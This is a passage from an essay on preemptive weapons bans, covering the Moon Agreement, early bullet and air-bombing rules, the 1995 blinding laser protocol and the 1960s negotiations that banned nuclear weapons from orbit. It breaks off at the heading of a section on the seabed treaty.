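The Moon Agreement suggests that acting early is not enough. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 1979, seven years after the last astronauts had left the Moon. No company had a lunar mine to protect, and no government had spent money on one. The agreement also dealt sensibly with Collingridge's dilemma, because Article 11 committed the parties to work out rules for exploiting the Moon's resources only when exploitation was "about to become feasible". Those rules would have to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

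The agreement entered into force in 1984, but it had only 17 parties at the start of 2025. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Saudi Arabia joined but withdrew in January 2024.

The Moon Agreement met organized opposition even though no lunar mining industry existed. The L5 Society, a group of enthusiasts for settling space, campaigned against US ratification because it thought nobody would invest in mining the Moon if an international body controlled the proceeds. Its members were defending an industry they hoped would exist one day, and even that distant, vague payoff was enough to motivate them.

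The two superpowers, which had insisted on their right to exploit the Moon, also had good reason to expect that they would be the first to mine it. Only the United States had put people on the Moon, and only the United States and the Soviet Union had brought back samples. Most developing countries could be just as sure that they would not be early miners. Although nobody knew whether lunar mining would ever be profitable, states could guess which countries would do it if it were. States can therefore be very early in the life of a technology and still have no veil of uncertainty, because a country with a long head start can often predict its own position decades ahead.

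A defender of the argument from timing could object that the Moon Agreement is an unfair test, because it would have shared out an activity rather than banned it. A rival's mine on the Moon also does a state much less harm than a rival's bomb overhead. If the leader gained 60 and the laggard lost only 10, an even chance of being either would be worth 25, so no state would want a ban, however uncertain it was about which it would be. It might still want a sharing rule as insurance against being the laggard. But that insurance would have had little appeal to the superpowers in 1979, because it would mostly have protected other states.

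### What failed rules leave behind

Some scholars of weapons law defend early rules on other grounds, which apply whether or not the leading states accept the rules at first. They use the term "ex ante regulation" for attempts to control a weapon by law before it exists or before armies have used it extensively. The term covers more than preemptive bans, since it includes partial limits and weapons that already work. Their cases are the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, the rules on bombing from the air and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

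They concede that drafters often guess wrong about how a technology will develop, and that governments are most likely to ban a new weapon when they expect little military benefit from it. But they think that an early rule that fails to control its target can still succeed through what later lawmakers make of it, and that people should judge early rules on both counts.

The law on bullets is the best example for this view. The ban agreed in St Petersburg in 1868 did not cover the expanding bullets from Dum Dum, but at The Hague in 1899 the chairman of the commission that dealt with them pointed out that Britain had already approved similar language in 1868. Other governments were keen on a ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Britain gave way by 1907 because it was worried about its reputation. The prohibition has held up well since, despite the gap in the 1868 ban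 and the mixed motives behind the 1899 one.

The process took much longer in air warfare. In 1907, while the balloon declaration was losing the support of most of the great powers, the conference extended the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by any means whatsoever", which includes attacks from the air. France, the leading air power, had proposed the change because it preferred one rule for all bombardment to a special rule against aircraft. The draft rules of 1923, which states never adopted, prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians. The League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings. States did not agree on formal rules for attacking land targets from the air until 1977, in an addition to the Geneva Conventions.

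This sequence shows that lawyers and diplomats reuse old rules, including ones that failed. It is harder to show that the early rules caused the later ones. The destruction of cities in the Second World War gave governments a strong reason to write the rules of 1977, and they might have done so even if no one had discussed balloons at The Hague. The delay also matters more for some technologies than for others. A bullet that is legal for thirty years does limited damage in that time, but a preemptive ban is usually meant to prevent the first use, and later law does not make up for failing to do so.

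The 1907 balloon declaration is still formally in force because the third peace conference, at which it was due to expire, never took place. The US War Department announced in May 1942 that it would not observe the declaration, but neither the United States nor China has formally withdrawn. Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries with cheap balloons that carry explosives and satellite navigation, which is lawful under the declaration because neither country is a party. Colonel Ted Richard, an American military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, recommends that the United States withdraw so that it can use such balloons too.

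## The view that political pressure closed off real options

If political pressure explains the preemptive bans, the campaigners deserve the credit for them, and without their efforts somebody might well have built the weapons.

Buono makes this case for space in *The Province of All Mankind*. He argues that from 1957 to 1969 American policy followed an idea later writers called the space sanctuary. Its supporters believed spaceflight could make relations between countries more peaceful, but only if governments kept war out of space from the start. Spaceflight enthusiasts had been spreading the idea for decades before anyone could reach orbit.

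### The campaign against weapons in space

The US Air Force was the main opponent of the sanctuary. Its leaders argued that American military supremacy in space would deter the Soviet Union, which General Bernard Schriever summed up as "space power is peace power". According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Air Force's missile division commissioned studies with titles such as "Earth Satellite Weapon System". The Air Force also spent $400 million on a space plane, the Dyna-Soar, before the Pentagon cancelled it in 1963.

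Lawyers were among the first to organize on the other side. Many thought governments had failed to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s because they acted too late, and they wanted to prohibit the worst uses of space before anyone could try them. Others thought this was premature. Chester Ward, the US Navy's senior lawyer, compared it to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. The lawyers who wanted early prohibitions had more influence on the Outer Space Treaty, but governments ignored their boldest proposals, such as a 1961 draft by the Inter-American Bar Association that would have banned war in space "forever".

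Scientists and the public protested after the American nuclear test above the Pacific in July 1962, which added to the radiation around the Earth and endangered satellites and astronauts. More than 700 British scientists appealed to their government for open discussion of future experiments in space. The astronomer Bernard Lovell called the test "an affront to the civilized world". However, these protesters objected to explosions in space, and their clearest success was the 1963 treaty that banned such tests. Buono argues that similar feelings helped to defeat plans for bombs in orbit, but that connection is less direct.

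Smaller countries put the orbital ban on the agenda. In the spring of 1962 Canada surprised American negotiators by proposing a ban on nuclear weapons in space that did not depend on wider disarmament. Mexico followed with a draft treaty in June 1963, and that October it submitted the resolution that the General Assembly adopted.

Poorer countries had mixed success when governments negotiated the treaty in 1966. Brazil got the promise that space activities would benefit all countries moved from the preamble into the first article. India thought it "disastrous" that the American draft did not ban conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, but failed to get the ban widened.

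Buono gives three main reasons why the Air Force lost. Weapons in space would have damaged the image of the United States in its contest with the Soviet Union. Officials also wanted other countries to accept American spy satellites, so they needed to distinguish the satellites from anything that looked aggressive. And many scientists thought the proposed weapons were useless. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, asked why anyone would launch a missile from the Moon, 240,000 miles away, when a missile on the ground would never be more than 5,000 miles from its target.

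The scientists' objection is the same as the sceptics' argument, and Buono accepts that keeping weapons out of space also served American interests. His history shows that political pressure contributed to the ban, but it is harder to tell whether the ban would have failed without that pressure.

The strategist Thomas Schelling disagreed with the moral objection, but his criticism is some of the best evidence that it influenced people on its own. He thought that bombs in orbit might make a surprise attack on the United States less tempting, and he blamed the public outcry against them on "intellectual laziness". He compared the critics to a man who gives up smoking to test his resolve and won't start again even when he learns that smoking is good for him. If Schelling was right, many people rejected the weapon without considering whether it would be useful.

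### How campaigners change the cost of a weapon

Political scientists called constructivists, who study this kind of rejection, argue that what a government wants depends partly on shared ideas about acceptable behaviour, and that campaigners can change those ideas. One constructivist, Richard Price, calls it "grafting" when campaigners attach a new issue to a norm that people already accept. Grafting is especially useful before anyone has used a weapon, because campaigners have no victims to show the public but can appeal to people's horror at an older weapon.

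Suppose a weapon is worth 60 to a state's armed forces, but allies and voters would inflict political damage of 70 on a government that deployed it. The government is then 10 better off without the weapon, so a sceptic who looked only at the moment of signing would find that the state lost nothing by joining a ban. But the armed forces would have kept the weapon if nobody had campaigned against it. A small loss from accepting a ban therefore supports the sceptics only if the loss would already have been small before the campaign began.

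### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons shows how a campaign for a ban can work. By the 1990s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Engineers could also design lasers to permanently blind enemy soldiers.

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland took a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference, arguing that blinding lasers would break the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They also raised the subject at the UN General Assembly. These early efforts failed, mainly because most governments did not know that anyone was developing the weapons and considered them science fiction.

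The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. The experts included soldiers, laser specialists, eye doctors, lawyers and psychologists who studied the effects of going blind. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* draws on the reports of these meetings. The experts predicted that the weapons would inevitably spread because they would be light and easy to carry, and the ICRC later said that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The experts expected terrorists and repressive governments to get hold of them, and thought that rich countries would be the only ones to have them for 20 or 30 years at most.

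Human Rights Watch believes this helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. It had campaigned for the laser ban and wrote this history in 2015 to argue for a similar ban on autonomous weapons, so it had a reason to emphasize how persuasive the campaign was. The argument about proliferation also appeals to military self-interest, so a government could accept it without having any moral objection to blinding people.

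Campaigners made the moral case against blinding lasers by appealing to objections people already held. In 1994 the ICRC published the pamphlet *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, and its campaign used photographs of soldiers whom poison gas had blinded in the First World War. Supporters of a ban also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none still blinded them.

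In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two models of laser that armies could use against people. This helped the campaign, because officials who had thought the weapons were far off could now see them for sale.

The United States was one of the main opponents of a ban. Its military lawyers had concluded that blinding soldiers deliberately was legal. It had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991, although its troops did not use them. Human Rights Watch also found that the Marine Corps had a "validated requirement", or formally recorded need, for a laser weapon.

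Then, in 1995, the Pentagon reversed its position. The defence secretary, William Perry, announced that it had prohibited the use of lasers to blind people and supported the negotiations. It cancelled its research programme shortly before governments were due to discuss the weapons. The Pentagon later made clear that it wanted to ban only intentional blinding, not accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes.

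The ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) records in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that delegates adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It entered into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC explains that the protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Parties may not use or transfer these weapons, but the protocol does not forbid developing or making them.

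It also leaves armies free to use lasers for finding targets, measuring distances and disabling enemy optical equipment, even if this blinds someone. The United States had made its support conditional on keeping these uses. Other governments, including Japan and the members of the European Union, also wanted to protect military lasers. Even Sweden, which had campaigned for the ban longest, insisted that it did not want to restrict laser technology in general.

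### Why this ban is a borderline case

The protocol on blinding lasers came at a later stage of the weapon's development than the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed. Blinding lasers already had developers, military sponsors and prototypes, and at least two were on the market. The ban was still arguably preemptive because no army had put them into regular use.

Even this is open to some dispute. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a range-finder during the Gulf War. The ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. But ordinary military lasers can also damage eyes, so the injury does not prove that Iraq had a weapon designed to blind. In a 1998 press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban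 Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC itself called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet deployed in battle.

The soldier's injury also shows how narrow the protocol is. He was looking through a magnifying instrument, so his vision was "enhanced". The ban would not cover a laser designed to blind only people using such instruments.

### Whether the lasers were worth having

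A sceptic would reply that governments gave up blinding lasers because the lasers had little value in battle. Human Rights Watch partly agrees, accepting that these weapons would not have transformed warfare. Armies can usually stop enemy soldiers with guns, and the ban still allowed the most valuable military uses of lasers.

But some governments did see value in the weapons. The United States had paid to develop them, and a branch of its armed forces had asked for one. China welcomed the protocol even though it was also developing lasers to damage eyesight. The cancelled American programme is better evidence of a real sacrifice than anything in the text of the Outer Space Treaty, although the sacrifice was probably small.

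Most governments had come to the same conference in Vienna mainly to tighten the rules on landmines. Representatives of nearly 70 non-governmental organizations followed the proceedings, and activists ran international media campaigns against mines. Yet delegates finished only the protocol on lasers, according to SIPRI. If public pressure were enough, they should have found it easier to agree on landmines, which were already killing and maiming civilians.

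The obvious difference is that armies relied on landmines and had large stocks of them. This suggests that campaigners can overcome a modest military interest more easily than an established one, which fits both the sceptics' view and the argument from timing. Campaigners got a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. So pressure can produce a ban on a widely used weapon, but may not persuade the states with the most powerful armies to join it.

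### Overruled officials and lasting norms

If political pressure closed off real options, the records should show that some officials wanted the banned technology and lost the argument. Buono finds such officials in the American armed forces, including military chiefs who objected to a ban on weapons in orbit and were overruled by President Kennedy. But armed services often ask for weapons that their governments have good reasons to refuse, so the evidence is much stronger if the people who made the decision also thought the weapon was useful and gave it up because of political pressure. For the environmental campaign against mining in Antarctica, the equivalent evidence would be that governments hoping to profit from minerals changed their position under pressure.

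This view also predicts that a ban can survive after the banned activity becomes valuable, because breaking it would still be shameful. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar point when the US Senate considered the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. He told senators that world opinion would help restrain a state thinking of violating the treaty.

The wider idea of a space sanctuary did not pass this test. *The Province of All Mankind* describes how satellites became much more useful to armed forces in the 1970s, and so more tempting targets. The Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons in late 1975, and the United States revived its own programme. In 1976 a panel appointed by President Ford concluded that nobody could enforce or verify a sanctuary in space. The narrower ban on nuclear weapons in orbit survived, perhaps because the treaty states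 it explicitly. But it may also have survived because bombs in orbit, unlike anti-satellite weapons, could still do little that missiles on the ground could not.

The laser ban has a good record so far. Twenty years after its adoption, Human Rights Watch reported that no state, inside or outside the protocol, had used blinding lasers in armed conflict, and suggested that stigma may be part of the reason. The ICRC had feared that cheap laser weapons would become widespread on battlefields, but they did not. The ban may have prevented their spread, or the experts may have overestimated how many armies would want them.

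## Nuclear weapons in orbit: what the superpowers gave up by 1967

The American government has declassified many of its papers on the orbital ban, including minutes of meetings where officials discussed what the United States would lose by it. The Soviet side is harder to judge, because most of the evidence is public speeches and conversations that American diplomats wrote down.

### How a bombardment satellite would have worked

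A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit because it is already moving at the satellite's speed. Bringing it down requires firing a rocket against the direction of travel. An object in an orbit 300 kilometres up moves at about 7.7 kilometres per second. Slowing it by 0.3 kilometres per second is enough to make it hit the ground about 16 minutes later and some 7,000 kilometres further on.

Dropping the bomb straight down would mean cancelling the whole 7.7 kilometres per second, and the propellant this takes grows exponentially:

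propellant per tonne of warhead = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed) − 1

With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the gradual descent takes about 0.1 tonnes of propellant for each tonne of warhead. The vertical drop takes about 12 tonnes, all of which another rocket must first carry into orbit. Robert Buchheim of the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, made the same point in a report for Congress. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, he thought a vertical drop would need far too much propulsion, but he considered the problem "entirely reasonable" if the bomb could travel several thousand miles on its way down.

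So the weapon was feasible, but the superpowers already had intercontinental missiles, which could usually have hit a chosen target sooner. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, and because the Earth turns beneath it, each orbit crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres west of the last. Steering a bomb far to one side of the satellite's track uses a lot of fuel, so the satellite has to wait until its orbit passes near the target.

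A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, whenever the order comes. A satellite whose bomb needs 16 minutes to descend can match that only if the order comes in the last 14 minutes before it reaches the release point for its target. If it reaches that point four times a day, it can match the missile for 56 minutes a day. Keeping one bomb always as ready as a single missile would therefore take at least 26 perfectly spaced satellites. They would also threaten other targets, but each could use its bomb only once.

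Accuracy was another problem, since firing the rocket one second late would move the point of impact by more than seven kilometres. According to *The History of US Antisatellite Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon's research directorate and systems analysts argued against orbital weapons around 1960 because they expected the weapons to cost more than missiles, to be much less accurate and less reliable, and to be harder to command and keep safe.

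Technicians could not replace a faulty part on a bomb in orbit, as they can in a missile silo. A satellite spends most of each circuit out of radio contact with any one ground station, and a malfunction might bring its bomb down on the wrong country. The satellite also follows a predictable path, often over enemy territory, so the enemy could track it for weeks and prepare to destroy it.

### What the advocates expected

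Supporters of the weapon disputed some of this, arguing that a satellite's height and speed would make it harder to detect and attack, that its bomb could reach a target within minutes of an order, and that it would need few ground installations and few people. Frank Bristow of the *Los Angeles Times* thought it might even make accidental nuclear war less likely, because a government whose weapon was safe from surprise attack could take time to check an alarm before responding. But American submarines with nuclear missiles began patrolling in 1960 and offered the same advantage.

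Other supporters based their case on what might become possible later. Roy Johnson, who ran the Pentagon's new research agency, accepted in 1958 that distant space probably had little military use with existing weapons. But he told Congress that twenty years of work might produce a "death ray", which a crew in orbit would be well placed to aim. Two Air Force engineers, Paul Bartlett and Relf Fenley, accepted that bombers in orbit would be very expensive, but pointed out that the Egyptians had paid for the pyramids. These arguments for keeping an option open are hard to refute because they don't depend on any particular weapon.

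Most senior officials were unconvinced. In 1955 the president's National Security Council concluded that launching weapons from satellites would "always be a poor choice". In 1958 the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombardment in its plans. Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt objected that the Soviet Union might be exploring it. President Eisenhower allowed preliminary studies, and Rand spent two years on the subject, but no American design went further.

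Soviet leaders encouraged the fear that they would go ahead. In August 1960 a Soviet capsule weighing about 10,000 pounds returned from orbit and landed within seven miles of its target, which Putt took as proof that the Soviet Union could deliver nuclear weapons the same way. A very large bomb landing seven miles off could still devastate a city, though it would probably leave a missile silo intact. In 1961, after two cosmonauts had flown, Nikita Khrushchev said the Soviet Union could replace them with "other loads" and direct those loads anywhere on Earth. Some Americans also feared that a huge bomb exploded in low orbit would do great damage on the ground, until a Pentagon official publicly corrected the damage estimates in 1963.

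In a 1962 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that an orbital weapon would have minimal military effectiveness in the near term. Until the end of the decade, they expected it to compare badly with missiles in accuracy, reaction time, flexibility and vulnerability. However, they thought the Soviet Union might launch one as propaganda, and they admitted that their ability to identify Soviet military space programmes was poor.

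A bomb passing overhead every day could frighten people and embarrass their government even if it was a bad weapon. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, traces President Kennedy's interest in a ban to this political problem. If that is right, Kennedy had reason to want the Soviet Union to give up orbital bombs even though he did not want them for the United States.

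### Starfish Prime

The armed forces were also interested in nuclear explosions in space. In late 1957 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos suggested that such an explosion could surround the Earth with a shell of trapped electrons that would disable incoming missiles. The United States exploded three small bombs over the South Atlantic in 1958 and found that the Earth's magnetic field did trap the electrons.

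On 8 July 1962 the United States carried out a much bigger test, Starfish Prime, which British scientists protested against. The 1.4-megaton explosion, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out hundreds of streetlamps and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Porteous (2025) writes in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and that the added radiation remained a hazard to spacecraft for five years. *The Province of All Mankind* counts at least six damaged satellites, including American and Soviet ones and Britain's first.

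The armed forces had wanted to know whether a nuclear explosion could disable satellites, and the test showed that it could. But such an explosion could not disable the enemy's satellites alone. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, had already opposed anti-satellite missiles. He argued that satellites mattered far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which could learn most of what it wanted to know from the American press.

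Less than a month after Starfish Prime, Kennedy met senior officials to discuss which of the remaining tests to drop. The astronaut Wally Schirra was about to fly, and Kennedy asked whether more radiation would rule out a journey to the Moon. He also saw that it would be hard to complain to the Soviet Union about electrons in orbit while "adding more electrons". Buono argues that people had mostly seen space as a frontier to explore, and that the test made them also see it as a physical environment they could pollute.

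Porteous goes further and writes that the Outer Space Treaty arose from the recognition that nuclear weapons threaten every satellite. The documents support this only indirectly. Canada had proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space before the Starfish Prime test, and Kennedy had already ordered a review of American policy. When senior officials met in October 1963 to settle the terms of a ban, they discussed missile defence and the bombing of cities, and the minutes contain nothing about damage to satellites. The test probably made the public and the president more receptive to a ban on orbital weapons, but it contributed more directly to the test ban of 1963.

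### Kennedy's question about inspection

Kennedy had ordered the review on 26 May 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962). He was mainly worried about American spy satellites, which were becoming the country's best source of information on Soviet missiles. He asked an interagency committee under the State Department to find a negotiating position that would protect these "highly classified programs" while letting the United States work for disarmament.

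The committee unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space, although *The Province of All Mankind* reports disagreements behind the recommendation. The United States insisted on inspection in any arms agreement, and a ban on orbital weapons seemed to require inspectors to look inside satellites before launch. According to Porteous, defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about the spy satellites. The government kept secret even the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran them. The committee also doubted that inspectors could reliably find a small warhead, and the United States had no way to detect one in orbit.

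The National Security Council considered the policy on 10 July, two days after Starfish Prime. The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) shows that the United States would generally refuse to let anyone inspect its satellites before launch. It would support a ban on orbital weapons only in the first stage of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which hardly anyone expected, and that treaty would provide for inspection.

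Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, published the first detailed account of the episode in 1980. According to the passages of his account quoted in *The History of US Antisatellite Weapon Systems*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reasoned that the United States could not accept inspection and should not agree to a ban without it. They concluded that the country should discuss arms control in space only as part of general disarmament. They also wanted to "keep open the option" of putting such weapons in orbit.

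In a July memorandum, Kennedy questioned the assumption that a ban needed inspectors. He asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection on every subject, and whether each side could instead watch the other with its own satellites, radars and sensors, known as national technical means. Porteous describes this as a rejection of the committee's advice. *The Province of All Mankind* describes Kennedy as closer to accepting the advice but wanting the alternative studied first. Either way, officials then examined a ban consisting only of declarations.

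On 5 September 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said there was little doubt that either superpower could do it, but that it was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. He warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union did it first.

The Joint Chiefs still opposed a ban. They thought progress in orbital weapons might soon make such weapons competitive with missiles launched from land and submarines. They argued that a ban would hamper American military work in space, set a precedent for agreements without inspection, and give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon in secret "with no fear of being overtaken". The last objection makes sense only if they thought the weapon might be worth having. They also distrusted the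 motives behind disarmament policy in general. *Memorandum from Gen. Decker to McNamara, September 10* (Decker, 1962) records their concern that a coming policy review would favour "politically expedient proposals".

Kennedy read the Joint Chiefs' comments and overruled them. On 2 October he approved a separate arms control measure for space, according to a memorandum from his aide Carl Kaysen (1962). He asked only that officials tell him before they proposed it at the United Nations or anywhere else.

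### The Soviet reply and Resolution 1884

Soviet diplomats first replied on 17 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. They told the Americans that the Soviet Union would accept a ban only if the United States removed its bases from Europe and Asia. The demand might mean that the Soviet government valued orbital weapons highly, but it had long wanted the bases gone and may simply have been asking for as much as it could.

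The crisis made both governments keener on arms control, but it also made American officials want protection in case the Soviet Union went ahead. The committee spent the spring of 1963 planning for that. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also kept open the option of an American weapon. Early that year he told Congress that if putting a warhead in space ever offered a military advantage, "we want to have the capability to put one quickly in space".

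In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that his government had been "very wary" of American demands for inspection. Garthoff assured him that the United States would not insist on inspection. Soon afterwards, on 19 September, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union was ready to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, and he no longer asked for the removal of American bases. Porteous gives Garthoff's personal initiative much of the credit. It clearly helped, but Kennedy had already accepted a ban without inspection a year earlier, and the test ban had just shown that the two governments could reach an agreement.

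The top American officials met on 8 October to settle the details. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* is the best evidence of how much they thought the United States would give up under the ban. The Joint Chiefs preferred a ban on "weapons of mass destruction" to one on "nuclear weapons". Their representative, General Hamlett, explained that they had wanted to reserve the right to place small nuclear weapons in orbit. The science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, understood that these would be for defence against missiles, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* describes them as anti-satellite weapons.

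Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked whether the Pentagon really wanted this exception. Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, replied that "no one had a clear idea" why the United States needed it. Wiesner pointed out that twenty small warheads could hit a city as surely as one large one, so a definition based on size would not work. Rusk said that if the United States could not tell people that the ban covered all nuclear weapons, it should not join, and Hamlett agreed.

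The Joint Chiefs would probably have fought harder for the exception if they had had a plan for nuclear weapons in orbit. Rusk also worried that moving too fast with the Soviet Union on "less significant matters" would create an illusion of progress. The other possible agreements he mentioned included consulates, air services and the sale of wheat.

Wiesner explained that the ban could work without inspectors because there were few objects in orbit, and between 100 and 500 new ones would be "a reason to worry". A useful force would need many satellites, since each would have to wait for its orbit to bring it within reach of a target, and an enemy would notice them. Wiesner opposed an exception for defensive weapons partly because large numbers of permitted nuclear satellites would remove this check. The need for so many satellites made the weapon less useful and the ban easier to verify.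 American negotiators used similar reasoning about the seabed a few years later.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), on 17 October. It welcomed the superpowers' stated intention not to station nuclear weapons in space and called on all states to refrain from doing so, but the call was not legally binding. Kennedy had preferred a resolution partly because an agreement with the Soviet Union would have caused trouble in Congress. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* shows that the Americans also planned to make a public statement that would give them grounds to withdraw or to raise inspection again.

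### Turning the resolution into a treaty

President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, when both countries were preparing to land people on the Moon. The State Department's immediate worry was that one of them would claim lunar territory. The American draft applied only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. American negotiators quickly accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any American plans. Accepting it would have been a major concession if the Air Force had been about to get an orbital bomb.

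Buono reports that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent of the text before negotiations began, and that they argued hardest about access to facilities. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to foreign bases on the Moon, while the Soviet Union would allow only reciprocal visits. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that let one state track satellites from its territory to offer the same to others. These disputes outlasted the formal session in Geneva, but the United States eventually accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand on tracking stations.

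The treaty therefore lets states visit one another's bases on the Moon, although nobody had built one yet. It gives them no right to inspect satellites in orbit, where nuclear weapons would be much more useful. States had to rely on national technical means, which in the 1960s could not show what was inside a satellite. The United States studied an interceptor, Program 922, that might have carried a detector for nuclear material close to satellites, but it never flew a test.

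When senators asked about this while considering the treaty in 1967, Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, admitted that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States knowing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. The Joint Chiefs no longer opposed the ban and asked only for better means of inspection. Buono attributes the Senate's 88 to 0 vote on 25 April partly to propaganda value, since no senator wanted to be seen voting for nuclear weapons in space.

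Vance's answer depended on what an orbital weapon was for. A handful of bombs would add little to an attack on cities by a country with hundreds of missiles, but a single bomb meant to disable satellites, as Starfish Prime had done by accident, could do enormous damage. Counting satellites would not reveal such a bomb. Porteous puts the number of tracked objects in space at more than 48,600, and argues that states now have the technology to inspect satellites but lack the political will. Inspectors would still have to get close, because the radiation from a warhead weakens with the square of the distance.

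### What the ban left free

The treaty's narrow scope limited what the superpowers gave up. They could still send missiles through space, put conventional weapons in orbit, and use satellites for communications, navigation and spying.

The freedom to spy from orbit mattered most to the United States. Buono calls tacit Soviet acceptance of spy satellites "the biggest prize of all", but the ban may not have secured it. At the meeting in October 1963, Rusk said the Soviet Union already appeared to accept reconnaissance and seemed to be doing it too, which would have given it an obvious reason to stop calling spy satellites illegal.

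The United States also kept its anti-satellite weapons. McNamara had approved the Army's Program 505 in May 1962, and the Pentagon had approved the Air Force's Program 437 in June 1963. Both used nuclear-armed missiles based on Pacific islands to destroy satellites, and both were ready for use by 1964. The systems were crude, with Program 505 needing five hours to respond to a threat and Program 437 needing 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Using either would have set off another nuclear explosion in space, but the treaty did not forbid these missiles because they stayed on the ground until launch.

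Neither text stopped states from developing or building orbital weapons. A declassified American memorandum, released in 2015 by the NRO, the spy satellite agency, predicted that Soviet officials would argue that Resolution 1884 banned putting such weapons in orbit but not producing them or supplying them to the armed forces. The Soviet Union was then working on its fractional orbital bombardment system and continued to do so.

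### What the record supports

The American record mostly supports the view that states gave up nothing they wanted. The civilians in charge of defence policy had thought orbital bombs inferior to missiles since before the first satellite. In October 1963 Kennedy said at a press conference that the United States would not put nuclear weapons in orbit whatever the Soviet Union did. A president who valued the weapon would have wanted something in return for that promise. Gilpatric had earlier warned that the United States would follow a Soviet deployment, which suggests that it might have broken the promise if the Soviet Union had deployed first, but even he described the weapon as irrational.

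Kennedy overruled his military advisers for the sake of a ban because he wanted to avoid the political trouble of Soviet bombs overhead and to make the American space programme look peaceful. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised him, also feared a "grim game" in which each new weapon in orbit would lead to a countermeasure and then to another weapon. So the United States expected to gain from the ban, even though it gave up little by accepting it.

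The agency's fear fits the argument from early timing, because officials did not know how far the Soviet Union had got or whether either side could build defences in time. The Joint Chiefs knew no more than the agency did, but they concluded that the United States should keep the option of putting nuclear weapons in orbit. In the simple model of a veil of uncertainty, a state that fears falling behind prefers a ban, but the Joint Chiefs feared that a ban would cause the United States to fall behind because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

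Early timing probably helped more by limiting how many people had a reason to defend the weapon. No American orbital bomb had got past the design stage, so a ban did not require anyone to close a factory or disband a unit. By contrast, the government had already approved two anti-satellite missiles before Resolution 1884. It would have had to cancel them if the ban had covered them, but the ban did not. The comparison is imperfect because the missiles were also useful as insurance against Soviet cheating.

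The evidence is weaker for the view that political pressure made the United States give up an option worth having. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, but they lost the argument to a president and a defence department whose own experts thought the weapon was poor. Canada and Mexico put a separate ban on the agenda, and concern about America's image helped to keep it there. Without these pressures, the United States might well have kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without promising to.

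It is harder to say what the Soviet Union gave up. It had heavier rockets, had boasted about orbital bombs, and was paying for the fractional system. But the ban did not stop that system, and the Soviet government eventually accepted the ban without getting the American bases removed. It may have been giving up little or have expected to get round the rule.

American intelligence agencies judged orbital weapons inferior to missiles only until the end of the 1960s, and the Joint Chiefs thought the weapons might become competitive sooner. The treaty has no expiry date, so if the Joint Chiefs had been right, the United States would have promised to forgo a useful weapon. But any party could leave on a year's notice, so officials did not have to agree about the weapon's future before they signed.

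## Nuclear weapons on the seabed: what the 1971 treaty left out

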